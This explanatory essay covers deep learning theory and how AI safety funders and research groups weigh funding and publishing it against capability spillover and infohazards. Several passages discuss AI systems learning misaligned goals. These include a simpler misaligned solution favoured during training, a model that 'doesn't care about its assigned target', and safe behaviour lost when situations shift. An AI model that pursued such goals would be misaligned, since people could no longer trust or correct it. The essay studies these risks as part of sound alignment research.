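# How AI safety funders and research groups decide whether to support and publish deep learning theory

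## Deep learning theory and why its funding and publication are disputed

Deep learning theory is the attempt to explain mathematically, often in the style of physics, how neural networks learn and why what they learn applies to new cases. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts with random parameter values and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network performs on a set of examples. Companies build systems with hundreds of billions of parameters this way, and they learn what works mostly by trial and error.

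Several funders that want to reduce the dangers of AI pay for deep learning theory because they hope it will make AI systems predictable. But many of the theorists share the worry that a company could use the same understanding to build stronger systems sooner. So funders have to decide whether to pay for the work, and research groups have to decide whether to publish their findings.

### The overfitting puzzle

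In their manifesto *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that a researcher can record every weight and gradient at every step of training. Training is still hard to understand because so many of these quantities interact. The fourteen theorists are optimistic about the field's future but concede that theory still plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning.

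The best-known puzzle is why large networks predict well despite having so many parameters. Suppose someone has measured five points on a straight line and wants a curve that predicts the sixth. A polynomial of degree 15 has sixteen coefficients, so infinitely many such polynomials run exactly through all five points, and most of them swing wildly in between. The textbook advice is therefore to use fewer parameters than data points, enough to capture the signal but too few to fit the noise. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) describes how modern networks break this rule. Error on new data does rise sharply as the number of parameters nears a critical value from below, but large networks operate far above that value, fit their training data without error, and still predict well. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*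 (2026) calls this by its common name, benign overfitting.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains this with the polynomial. It keeps all the coefficients but adds to the loss a penalty that grows with the order of the term, the sum of γʲ·wⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient on xʲ and γ is a number greater than 1. If γ is 10, a coefficient on x² adds ten times as much to the penalty as an equal one on x. The curve through the five points with the lowest penalty is now the straight line, or something very close to it, and the higher-order terms contribute only when they are needed to fit the data. Wilson compared a degree-2 polynomial, an unpenalised degree-15 one and a penalised degree-15 one on three problems of differing complexity, with varying amounts of data. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two throughout.

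A guarantee that statisticians have had for decades points the same way. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n)

Here R(h) is the expected error of a solution h on new data, R̂(h) is its error on the n training examples, Δ is the range the error can span, and P(h) is the weight someone gave h before seeing any data. The bound doesn't include the number of parameters, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if training produces a function with a high prior weight, which in practice can mean one that compresses to a small file.

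Wilson concludes that generalisation in deep learning never called for new principles. This seems right as far as the guarantee goes, but it leaves much unexplained. Nobody adds a penalty like the polynomial's to a language model, so any bias towards simple functions must come from the model's architecture and training procedure, and no one can yet say exactly what that bias is. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether networks minimise some precise notion of complexity and, if so, which one.

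### Three approaches from physics and statistics

Effective theories of wide networks treat each layer as if it had infinitely many neurons, and some then add corrections for finite size. The results depend on how the network's output is scaled. With one scaling, the weights barely change during training, which makes the mathematics solvable, but the network learns no new internal features. Scaling the output down further lets the network learn such features but makes the analysis harder.

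Physicists began developing the statistical mechanics of learning in the 1980s. It is used to calculate how a typical network behaves on average, whereas classical learning theory is used to prove what must hold even in the worst case.

Singular learning theory (SLT), founded by Sumio Watanabe, is a theory of Bayesian statistics that relates what a model learns to the geometry of its loss function. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters and revises these probabilities as data come in. Classical theorems about this process assume that any change in the parameters changes the function the model computes, which is false for neural networks. For example, if a neuron's output is always zero, changing the weight on that output has no effect on what the network computes. The best settings therefore form flat regions of complicated shape, rather than a single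 point at the bottom of a bowl as in the classical theory.

The theory measures this flatness, which its practitioners call degeneracy, with a number λ, the learning coefficient. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on SLT, gave the simplest case to the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview of May 2024. If the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of ten squares, λ is 10/2, or 5. If two of the ten directions are flat, eight squares remain and λ is 4. A lower λ means a simpler solution that takes up more room. The central formula then scores each region of parameter space, to leading order, as

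n·L + λ·log n

where L is the lowest loss in the region and n the number of examples. The Bayesian learner puts most of its probability on the region with the lowest score. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, and a λ lower by 1. On these two terms the simple solution wins until n reaches about 650; after that the first term dominates and the probability jumps to the complex one. SLT researchers call such a jump a phase transition.

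The theory describes an idealised learner, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent. Murfet acknowledged this gap. His group had seen stages of development in language models of about three million parameters, but he told Filan that nobody knew whether the idea mattered for very large ones.

### What safety funders hope to get

The overfitting puzzle concerns performance on new examples from the same source as the training data. People who hope theory will improve safety want something harder, a basis for predicting how a trained system will behave in situations nobody tested.

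*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument for wanting this. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently when the situation changes. Tests that both networks pass cannot distinguish them. The SLT formula makes this concern more precise. Suppose the simple region contains a misaligned solution, meaning one that pursues something other than what people want, and the complex region contains the intended solution. Even if the data specify the intended solution perfectly, the Bayesian learner can still put more weight on the simple one while n is small. The paper hypothesizes that gradient descent behaves like the Bayesian learner in this respect.

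Resolution is a new nonprofit whose work includes alignment theory. Its founders want principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in training and in chosen tests will extend to long real-world tasks, where no one can control the conditions. They do not expect a complete theory of deep learning, and they say that no single one of their research bets is highly likely to succeed.

In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025), a founder of the research group Timaeus, says that singular learning theory "solves" (his quotation marks) the problem of generalizing to new data from the same source, for Bayesian learners. When the source changes slightly, his group calculates a first-order correction by giving some of the training data a little more weight and working out how a given property of the model responds. For drastically different situations, he offers the hope,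 familiar from physics, that a few more terms of the expansion will be enough. Safety funders worry about these large shifts, so the part of the theory they most want hardly exists yet.

### Why the same theory can make systems more capable

A theory of deep learning could make AI both safer and more capable. Hoogland's talk opens with the history of steam engines to argue that theory can improve safety. After a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, Parliament set up a select committee, and in the following decades physicists worked out the thermodynamics that engineers had lacked. But thermodynamics also explains how to get more work out of a given amount of coal, and Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to bring both kinds of benefit. They list firmer foundations for AI safety alongside better performance for the same computing budget, faster training and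 less tuning by hand, and they point to cases where theory already helps with tuning.

Alignment and capabilities work share their basic methods. Hoogland writes that "alignment techniques are capability techniques", and his examples support him. A model gains general ability by learning to predict the next word of internet text, and becomes an assistant through the same training on examples of helpful conduct. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at reasoning when an automatic checker grades its mathematics answers, and better-mannered when the training uses people's preferences instead. Because only the data differ in these cases, a theory of how training data shape a model would help anyone choosing the data, whatever their purpose. Hoogland's long-term aim, which he calls patterning, is to design the data so that a model has the values and capabilities its makers specified.

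Capability spillover, which some writers call a capabilities externality, occurs when research motivated by safety makes AI systems more capable. Filan put to Murfet the objection that a better theory of deep learning might be about as useful for causing catastrophe as for preventing it, or more so, in which case people who want to prevent it should leave the subject alone. Murfet was most concerned that if AI progress stalled for want of some real insight, a theory of how data become structure inside a network might supply it, and engineers could work backwards from the theory to better architectures. He said he had no systematic way of weighing this risk, though he and his colleagues had discussed it at length. Timaeus had already acknowledged the same risk when it announced itself, along with the risk that scientists it drew into alignment research might also end up speeding up AI.

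A published theorem is available to everyone and cannot be recalled. People discussing this problem use a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined "information hazard" in a 2011 paper, according to LessWrong's *Information Hazards*. His definition, quoted in *What are information hazards*, covers any risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. People in AI circles shortened the term to "infohazard" and began using it in more than one sense. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) distinguishes two. The first is information that harms the person who hears it, so that they would rather not have heard it. The second is information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads or reaches the wrong people.

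"Infohazard" can mean information that endangers the person who hears it or information that endangers everybody else, and the two call for different precautions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the second use in a July 2022 post, which GreaterWrong's *Information Hazards* lists under the title "Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info". Two weeks later, Conjecture adopted a narrow version of the second meaning in its policy, defining an infohazard as information whose spread would speed up the development of dangerous AI. This is the version that matters for deep learning theory, and Conjecture's examples included a specific theory that leads to faster ways of training networks.

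### The funders and the research groups

Three funders matter most here. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large American grantmaker with a long-standing programme on the risks of AI. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes mostly smaller grants, many to individual researchers. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI and funds outside research through its Alignment Project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported the project's initial funding as £15 million, and Resolution later put the figure at £30 million.

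On the research side, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, worked on the mathematics of alignment long before large language models existed. Conjecture, a London company, set out in 2022 to do alignment research under rules of secrecy. Timaeus took up SLT as a route to alignment in 2023, with an initial grant of $142,000. Resolution brings together researchers from Timaeus and the UK institute's alignment team. It launched in June 2026 as Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*) and now has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

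The people who judge whether a piece of theory is worth funding or safe to publish have often worked with the people who wrote it. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK institute, became the head of Resolution. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger helped lead the funding of Timaeus and advised it, and he had earlier commented on the draft of Conjecture's policy.

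## Has theory made AI systems more capable?

In the May 2024 interview, Murfet told Filan that progress in AI capabilities had so far required "essentially no theory". He thought deep learning had worked because it was, in some sense, easy. Large networks improve when people do fairly sensible things with them, and he had seen nothing in the field that needed the depth of understanding behind some advances in mathematics and physics. If he is right, theory has contributed little to AI capabilities so far.

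Several results look like exceptions. For each, it matters whether engineers would soon have reached the same result without the theory, and whether AI safety funders paid for the work.

### Tuning a large model on a small one

The best candidate for theory that has made AI systems more capable concerns hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. One of the most important is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. If it's too low, the network learns slowly, and if it's too high, training breaks down. Engineers can try dozens of values on a small network, but trials on a network with billions of parameters cost too much. They have long used small models to guess the settings for large ones, with mixed success because the best learning rate changes with a network's width, the number of neurons in a layer. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu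 and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers with 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer, and the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten across that range.

They explain the problem with a very small network. It multiplies an input x by n weights U, then combines the n results using n output weights V. Under the usual settings, the entries of U start at about 1 and those of V at about 1/√n, which keeps the first output moderate at any width. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds a multiple θ of U to V, which adds the term θ·(U·U)·x to the output. Since U·U is a sum of n squares, each about 1, this term is about nθx. That is 256θx in a network with 256 neurons and 8,192θx in one with 8,192, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network is far too large for the wide one.

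Lowering the learning rate everywhere doesn't solve this, because some parts of a wide language model, such as its representations of individual words, would then hardly learn. Maximal update parametrization, or µP, scales each layer separately. In the example, the output weights start at about 1/n and their learning rate shrinks by a factor of n, while the learning rate of the input weights grows by the same factor. The troublesome term becomes θ·(1/n)·(U·U)·x, or about θx at any width. These rules came from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. Under µP, wide networks of different widths respond to the learning rate in much the same way, so engineers can tune it on a narrower network and use the same value for a wider one.

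The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The team cut the width from 4,096 to 256, leaving about 40 million parameters, then searched for good settings on this smaller model and copied them to the full one. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The resulting model had a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, against 2.03 for a re-run with the original settings, and its scores were comparable to those of a GPT-3 model twice its size. But the team reports two flaws in the comparison. The re-run used a different form of attention by mistake, and the new model used higher numerical precision because training kept diverging at the lower one. Either could account for part of the gain.

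A smaller experiment on translation gives a cleaner comparison. With the same amount of compute, the team could try 5 combinations of settings on the full model, or try 64 on a copy a quarter as wide and transfer the best to the full model using µP. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with µP, while the 25th percentile rose more, from 33.62 to 35.27. When the team transferred the settings without µP, training diverged. µP therefore made tuning much more reliable for the same compute and slightly improved the typical model.

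It seems unlikely that engineers would soon have found µP by trial and error, without the theory. They might have found a rule for the learning rate alone, but µP changes the starting weights and learning rates of several layers together, and the method fails if only one of them is right. Even so, the theory covers only part of what works. The evidence for copying settings across depth, batch size or training length is purely experimental. Simon and colleagues add that the mathematics describes infinite width, whereas the practical value depends on how quickly the best settings stabilise as width grows.

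*Tensor Programs V*, the fifth paper in a series, describes µP's success in its introduction as the first major practical benefit of the theory in the earlier papers. Yang and Hu listed Microsoft addresses, and part of the work took place during a Microsoft residency, so Microsoft paid for at least some of it from an ordinary company budget.

### Scaling laws

Neural scaling laws probably mattered more to the industry, and they owe much less to theory. A scaling law is a formula that relates a network's loss to its size, its training data or the computing power spent on it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). When data were plentiful, the loss followed

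L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary, and N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The team fitted similar curves for data and computing power and used them to work out how to spend a budget. On their figures, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model a little over five times larger and use a little under twice as much data.

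Kaplan is a physicist, and the approach resembles the way physicists found the gas laws. The team picked a few large-scale quantities, plotted them on logarithmic axes and looked for straight lines. They offered some theoretical motivation for one of the formulas, but they fitted the exponents to data instead of deriving them.

Earlier theory had pointed to quite different numbers. Hestness and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, report that most theoretical work on error and data size gave exponents of 0.5 or 1. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the data would cut the error by 29%. With the 0.095 that Kaplan's team measured, it cuts the loss by about 6%. (Error and loss aren't the same quantity, so the comparison is rough.)

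Later work confirms that these laws were measurements. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that Hoffmann and others fitted a similar law in 2022 and got different coefficients. It warns that the formula itself may also depend on the architecture and the range of sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of the theory, calls a scaling law a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

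The result would almost certainly have come anyway. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1993. Hestness's team had found power laws in vision, language and speech by 2017. Before Kaplan's paper appeared, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) set out to predict a network's error from its size and data. All ten members of Kaplan's team had OpenAI affiliations, so this too looks like company research rather than a project a safety funder chose to support.

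Theorists began explaining scaling laws after they had been observed, as *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes, and are still catching up. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent for how loss falls with more training data from two properties of text. First, a longer context makes the next token easier to predict, but the remaining benefit shrinks as n^−γ, where n is the length of the context. Second, a model needs about n^2β tokens of training data to detect a connection between words n tokens apart. A model trained on P tokens can therefore use a context of about P^(1/2β) tokens, and the part of the loss that more data can remove should fall as P^(−γ/2β).

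This prediction matched the curves of GPT-2-style models trained on Wikipedia text. The team estimated γ from the losses of a model they had already trained, so the prediction did not rely entirely on the text. The work is still an advance in explanation, but by then companies had been using scaling laws to plan training runs for years.

### H3 and Hyena

The designers of two alternatives to the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, drew on mechanistic interpretability, which many people research for the sake of safety. Researchers in this field take a trained network apart to find out which algorithms it has learned. Simon and colleagues describe the field as closely associated with the AI company Anthropic and the AI safety community. One of its best-known findings is the induction head, a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word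 and predicts whatever came after it. If a text has mentioned Harry Potter once, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears.

A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead keep a running summary, which takes less computation on long texts, but in 2022 they were worse than Transformers at predicting language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason with two artificial tasks from the study of how Transformers learn from their prompts. In the induction-head task, the model must recall the token that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads a sequence such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and must answer 2.

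The existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on the first task and imperfectly on the second. The team concluded that these models were poor at recalling what followed a given event and at comparing distant tokens, and designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part stores the last few tokens, another can hold a token for the rest of the text, and multiplications between them compare tokens. The table gives accuracy on the two tasks for two-layer models, and perplexity on web text for models of about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

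| Model | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention (Transformer) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

The diagnosis clearly helped, since H3 closed most of the gap to the Transformer. The more striking claim, that H3 could beat a Transformer, is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability because it is based on a hybrid that kept two attention layers. That hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.6, but Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, even though without attention it had barely beaten guessing on the induction-head task. H3's special design therefore made little difference once the model had some attention. The gains in training speed came from separate engineering work, a faster way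 to run the calculation on graphics processors.

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended this idea by using tests of this kind, which take little compute, to guide design. Their architecture, Hyena, solved associative recall perfectly with 10 or 20 different symbols, but its accuracy fell to 98% with 30 and 85% with 40. Architectures that did better on the harder versions also tended to have a lower loss on a large collection of real text. The team suggested that designers might one day predict the performance of large models from experiments on models with one or two layers. They presented this link as a correlation and described the tests only as potentially predictive.

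None of this contradicts Murfet, because he was talking about theory and interpretability is mostly experimental. But it is a fairly clear case of capability spillover, and anyone deciding what to publish has the same problem whether the finding is a theorem or an experiment. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, credits H3 as the first model to close most of the gap. The spillover may still have been modest, because tests of associative recall are older than the work on induction heads, and a team trying to repair state space models would probably have arrived at something similar. Fu's team worked at Stanford and Buffalo, which doesn't suggest that safety funders paid for H3 but doesn't rule it out.

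### Choosing training data with singular learning theory

SLT is the theory that safety funders have most plainly paid for. In January 2026 two researchers at Timaeus, Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used it to steer what a network learns. Their tool is the susceptibility, which measures how much some property of the model changes when one kind of training data becomes slightly more common. They collect these numbers in a matrix χ, with a row for each property and a column for each kind of data. A small change dh in the mix of data then changes the properties by

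dμ = χ · dh

To find the change in the data (dh) that would produce a desired change in the model's properties (dμ), they reverse this calculation with dh = χ† · dμ. The pseudoinverse, χ†, gives the smallest change in the data that works. With one property and one kind of data, this is ordinary division. If one more percentage point of some kind of text raises the property by 0.2, raising it by 0.1 takes half a percentage point.

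In a three-million-parameter language model, giving more weight to the tokens the method picked out made the induction circuit, which includes the induction heads, form earlier. Giving those tokens less weight delayed the circuit or stopped it from forming.

The second experiment is closer to what safety researchers want. Wang and Murfet trained networks to judge whether strings of brackets were balanced, a task where two algorithms got every training example right. One checks that the brackets nest properly. The other only counts them, so it would accept ")(". As both have the same loss, the Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower learning coefficient λ, by odds of roughly n^Δλ, where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of 100 to 1. Wang and Murfet changed the weights of the training examples to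 raise the λ of the algorithm they didn't want, and the share of networks that learned each algorithm shifted. These networks learned by gradient descent, so the result somewhat supports the assumption that gradient descent behaves like the Bayesian learner.

Neither experiment made a model more capable in the usual sense. Making a useful circuit appear sooner comes close, but Wang and Murfet claim control over a model's internal structure, not a better language model or a cheaper training run. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses the same quantities to find the conditions under which training data are most informative, and reports that retraining on data sampled differently confirmed this. SLT did improve learning in this case, but the task was to model percolation, random patterns of open and closed sites on a grid. Developers of large models already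 adjust their training data by experiment and have other methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its data, so SLT would have to outperform those methods before it changed anything at a frontier lab.

### How far Murfet's claim holds

Nobody seems to have surveyed theorists about the practical uses of their work. The closest substitute is the manifesto by Simon and colleagues, who want to show that theory is worth doing and so have reason to look for uses. Their short list consists of scaling laws, µP, some optimizers (the procedures that update the weights during training) and some methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. They call these "local theories" of small pieces of deep learning.

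They also discuss an older rule of thumb, that an engineer who doubles the number of examples in each training step should double the learning rate too. Theorists have explained why this works for the simplest optimizer. For adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight, they have argued that the learning rate should rise only with the square root of the number of examples, so doubling the examples would raise it by a factor of about 1.4. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions how often, if at all, several of the puzzles theorists like to explain occur in practice, though it still sees value in studying them.

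Murfet's claim that progress had not *required* theory holds up well. OpenAI trained GPT-3 before µP existed, and the scaling laws came from measurements. Theory has still contributed µP, which trial and error would probably not have produced soon. It may have made other contributions that outsiders can't see, since companies now publish little about how they train their best models.

The record is also a poor guide to what a better theory would do. In the same interview, Murfet said that experiments tend to yield results roughly in proportion to the effort researchers put in, but that a single advance in theory can suddenly explain many things. He also said his view of the trade-off between safety and capabilities could look foolish within six months, so even he would not want a funder to treat the past record as conclusive.

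## The argument over whether safety money should pay for theory

AI companies have needed little theory so far, but a funder deciding on a grant has to guess whether that will change and whether alignment can succeed without theory. Filan raised both questions together in his 2024 interview with Murfet.

### The four cases

A goal is theory-blocked if nobody can reach it without new theoretical understanding, however many experiments they run. Filan suggested how to think about four cases, where only alignment, only capabilities, both, or neither is theory-blocked.

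Filan thought that if alignment is blocked by a lack of theory and capabilities aren't, people who want to prevent a catastrophe should be very interested in theory, because they need it and the companies don't. If capabilities are blocked and alignment isn't, theory mostly does harm. If both are blocked, or neither is, he thought people would have to think harder about how much theory speeds up each.

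The stakes of funding theory are much higher if progress towards both dangerous and safe AI systems is blocked without it. One theoretical advance could then restart progress towards both, and a great deal would depend on which came first. If neither needs theory, both will arrive anyway, and theory only affects how soon.

Murfet thought the evidence so far pointed to the first case, because alignment, unlike capabilities, didn't seem to have "benefited tremendously from empirical work". He added that the big AI companies believe in empirical alignment research and that he didn't know they were wrong.

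### Does alignment need theory?

Murfet suspects that alignment is a different kind of problem from getting AI to work at all, mainly because some patterns in data go deeper than others. Arithmetic, an example he takes from the alignment researcher Nate Soares, helps to explain an enormous variety of scenes, so many different examples push a model to learn it. Much alignment work consists of training a model on data chosen to produce good behaviour, but that behaviour may depend on a much smaller set of examples. If the model's situation then changes a lot, it might keep the deep pattern and lose the shallow one. It would still be competent but would no longer behave as its makers intended.

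Nobody has shown that networks work this way, and Murfet presented it as a question for theorists to study. He hopes SLT will provide a way to measure how well each structure inside a network would survive a change in the data. A developer could then check whether a safe behaviour was deep or shallow before relying on it. In 2024 his group had ideas for doing this, but the work was at a very early stage.

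The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) reaches a similar conclusion because tests can find failures but can't establish that a whole class of failures is absent. RESI's founders include cryptographers, and they want to copy what worked in cryptography, where researchers turned vague ideas about security into exact definitions and then designed mechanisms to satisfy them. But RESI still lists rigorous definitions of safety among the things it has to produce.

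Many researchers think alignment doesn't need deep learning theory. Murfet suspected that success with deep learning had made computer scientists overconfident about alignment. Filan's explanation was more charitable: many optimists think the key to alignment is already in the data and people only have to find a way to use it. If they are right, progress on alignment doesn't depend on theory, and the main reason for funding theory disappears.

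An older forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, made a different complaint. It estimated that the world had about 300 alignment researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning capabilities, and objected that many of the 300 were doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real models. Someone could accept this and still believe that alignment needs theory, since the complaint is more about whether the theory people write is likely to help.

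### Why Murfet went ahead

Murfet's case for doing the work doesn't depend on settling these questions. He considered two futures. In the first, fairly ordinary engineering takes AI to dangerous levels of capability. Theorists add little to the danger because companies get there without them, though he would still avoid research that seemed especially likely to help capabilities. In the second, progress stalls, perhaps because current models can't easily represent some of the reasoning that people do, and he feared that theory might end the stall. He called the trade-off in this future "more mixed", and associated this second view with Alexander Oldenziel, who had first drawn him into alignment research.

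He went ahead anyway because alignment might turn out not to be so hard. He imagined humanity facing disaster and then learning that a fairly small number of people could have averted it by thinking hard for a few years. He would find that extremely embarrassing, and he thought people should try unless someone had a very strong argument that trying was dangerous.

This puts a heavy burden of proof on the people who object, since nobody can show in advance which theorem will be dangerous. Murfet and his colleagues had no systematic method, so they favoured directions that seemed to offer a good ratio of alignment benefit to capability benefit. He couldn't see that the ratio was too low for their current work. Murfet is an expert, but he was judging his own research, so a funder would want a second opinion.

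He said he would reconsider if capabilities plateaued and new theory looked likely to end the plateau. He would also value theory less if capabilities seemed stuck while the companies' experiments were solving the core problems of alignment, because theory might then be unnecessary for safety but exactly what was needed to advance capabilities. However, a plateau would be a late warning, because theorists might have published several years of relevant work by the time anyone recognised it.

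### Soares's two analogies

Soares took up the same problem in 2018, when he led MIRI. MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would help people think clearly about alignment, and he wanted to know what else those concepts might make possible. He compared them to two older pieces of mathematics.

Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors. Ordinary software stores a number as a single approximate value, whereas interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound. Each operation then turns bounds on the input into bounds on the result. For example, if a number lies between 1.96 and 2.25, its square root lies between 1.4 and 1.5. The method takes careful thought to work out and doesn't make calculations faster. People use it only to be sure that an error isn't larger than they assumed. Soares wrote that if alignment theory turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread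 it as widely as possible so that the people building AI would adopt it.

Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms. This is true even though probability theory alone can't recognise a picture of a cat, and a programmer can write an image classifier without thinking much about it. A theory of alignment might similarly open up new ways of building AI, and in that case Soares found it much less clear that publishing it widely would do good.

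He thought both outcomes were plausible and could not reliably tell them apart early, because it is hard to know what ideas will follow five or ten years after an insight. He was also considering a different kind of theory. MIRI wanted new foundations for AI as an alternative to gradient descent, whereas deep learning theory describes systems that companies already build, so its results may reach engineers sooner. For example, µP was applied directly to tuning models with less compute.

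Still, some results in deep learning theory look more like interval arithmetic. Murfet gave Filan an example about which solutions a learner prefers. Hubinger and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had explored what could go wrong if training favours solutions with short descriptions. Murfet and his student Will Troiani studied a version of this with idealised computers instead of neural networks. They found that the Bayesian learner also has some preference for programs that keep working when their instructions go slightly wrong, so a short program can lose to a longer one with some redundancy. If neural networks have the same preference, knowing this would help people judge which dangerous solutions training might produce, and it's hard to see how a company would use it to train a better model.

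Soares's first obstacle in a later post, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, is that alignment and capabilities are "likely intertwined". He expected that anyone who could see in detail how a language model calculates its answers would find many coincidences and hacks, and would see that the model doesn't care about its assigned target in the way people would want. Presumably that person could also replace some of the hacks with something better, which would make the model more capable.

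The worry is weaker if timelines are short. If existing methods are already close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, a new theory has little time to influence capabilities, and most of its effect comes from applying it directly to deep learning systems. Soares accepted this reasoning in 2018 but wouldn't rely on it, because people at MIRI disagreed about timelines and he didn't want a course of action that was safe only if time was short.

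### A worked example

A small formula makes it easier to combine these considerations. It is a simplification for illustration, with invented numbers, and doesn't come from Filan, Murfet, Soares or any funder:

Net value = q · [a·B·(1 − c) − k·H·(1 − s)]

Here q is the chance that a theory programme succeeds, a is the chance that a lack of theory is blocking alignment, and k is the chance that it is blocking capabilities. B is the benefit of removing the block on alignment, and H is the harm of removing the block on capabilities. If the programme keeps its results secret, it loses a share c of the benefit and prevents a share s of the harm.

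Suppose q is 0.1, a is 0.6, B is 1 and H is 2, and the programme publishes everything, so c and s are both zero. If k is 0.2, the net value is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4), or +0.02. If k is 0.4, the net value is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.8), or −0.02. Nobody can estimate k precisely, and a moderate change in it turns a useful grant into a harmful one.

The table breaks the calculation down into Filan's four cases, on the assumption that the two blocks are independent.

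| Case | Value if the theory succeeds | Chance if k = 0.2 | Chance if k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only alignment blocked | +1 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Only capabilities blocked | −2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Both blocked | −1 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Neither blocked | 0 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

With these numbers, a funder breaks even when k is 0.3. The chance of success, q, changes the size of the total but not its sign. The size matters when the funder compares theory with other grants, because a small positive value isn't enough if the same money would do more good elsewhere.

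At k = 0.4, secrecy can make the grant worthwhile, but only if it preserves enough of the benefit. If secrecy prevents half the harm (s = 0.5) and loses a fifth of the benefit (c = 0.2), the net value is +0.008. If it loses half the benefit (c = 0.5), the net value is −0.01, which is better than publishing but worse than never funding the work.

Soares named several drawbacks of secrecy that would raise c. A group that shares less gets less feedback and has more trouble recruiting, and if it releases a result late, others have less time to build on it. He also noted that someone else may find the same result in the meantime, which would lower s because withholding a theorem prevents little harm once another group has published it.

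The formula's most serious omission is timing. It values the case where both goals are blocked at 1 − 2 = −1, as though benefit and harm arrived at the same time. If the theory made alignment work long before it made AI more powerful, that case might be worth +0.5, and the net value at k = 0.4 would rise from −0.02 to +0.016.

The formula also counts harm only when capabilities are blocked, although µP made tuning cheaper when nothing was blocked. It uses a single chance of success for both effects, but a theory could help alignment without ever helping capabilities, as in Soares's interval arithmetic case. It ignores the possibility that a company or another funder would have paid for the same work. It also assigns no value to negative findings, although strong evidence that a popular method will fail could be valuable even if nobody ever found a better one. Resolution intends to use its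 grant from Coefficient Giving either to make progress on alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

### Nielsen's objection

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) disputes the assumption behind the argument so far, that successful alignment research does good. In *ASI existential risk*, he argues that much of it brings catastrophe closer. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task.

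Nielsen worries less about losing control of such a system than about the power it would give to whoever used it. Deep understanding of nature tends to produce both benefits and weapons. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine and electronics, but also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligent system might discover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. If such recipes exist, an AI that obeys its users perfectly could still help one of them end civilisation.

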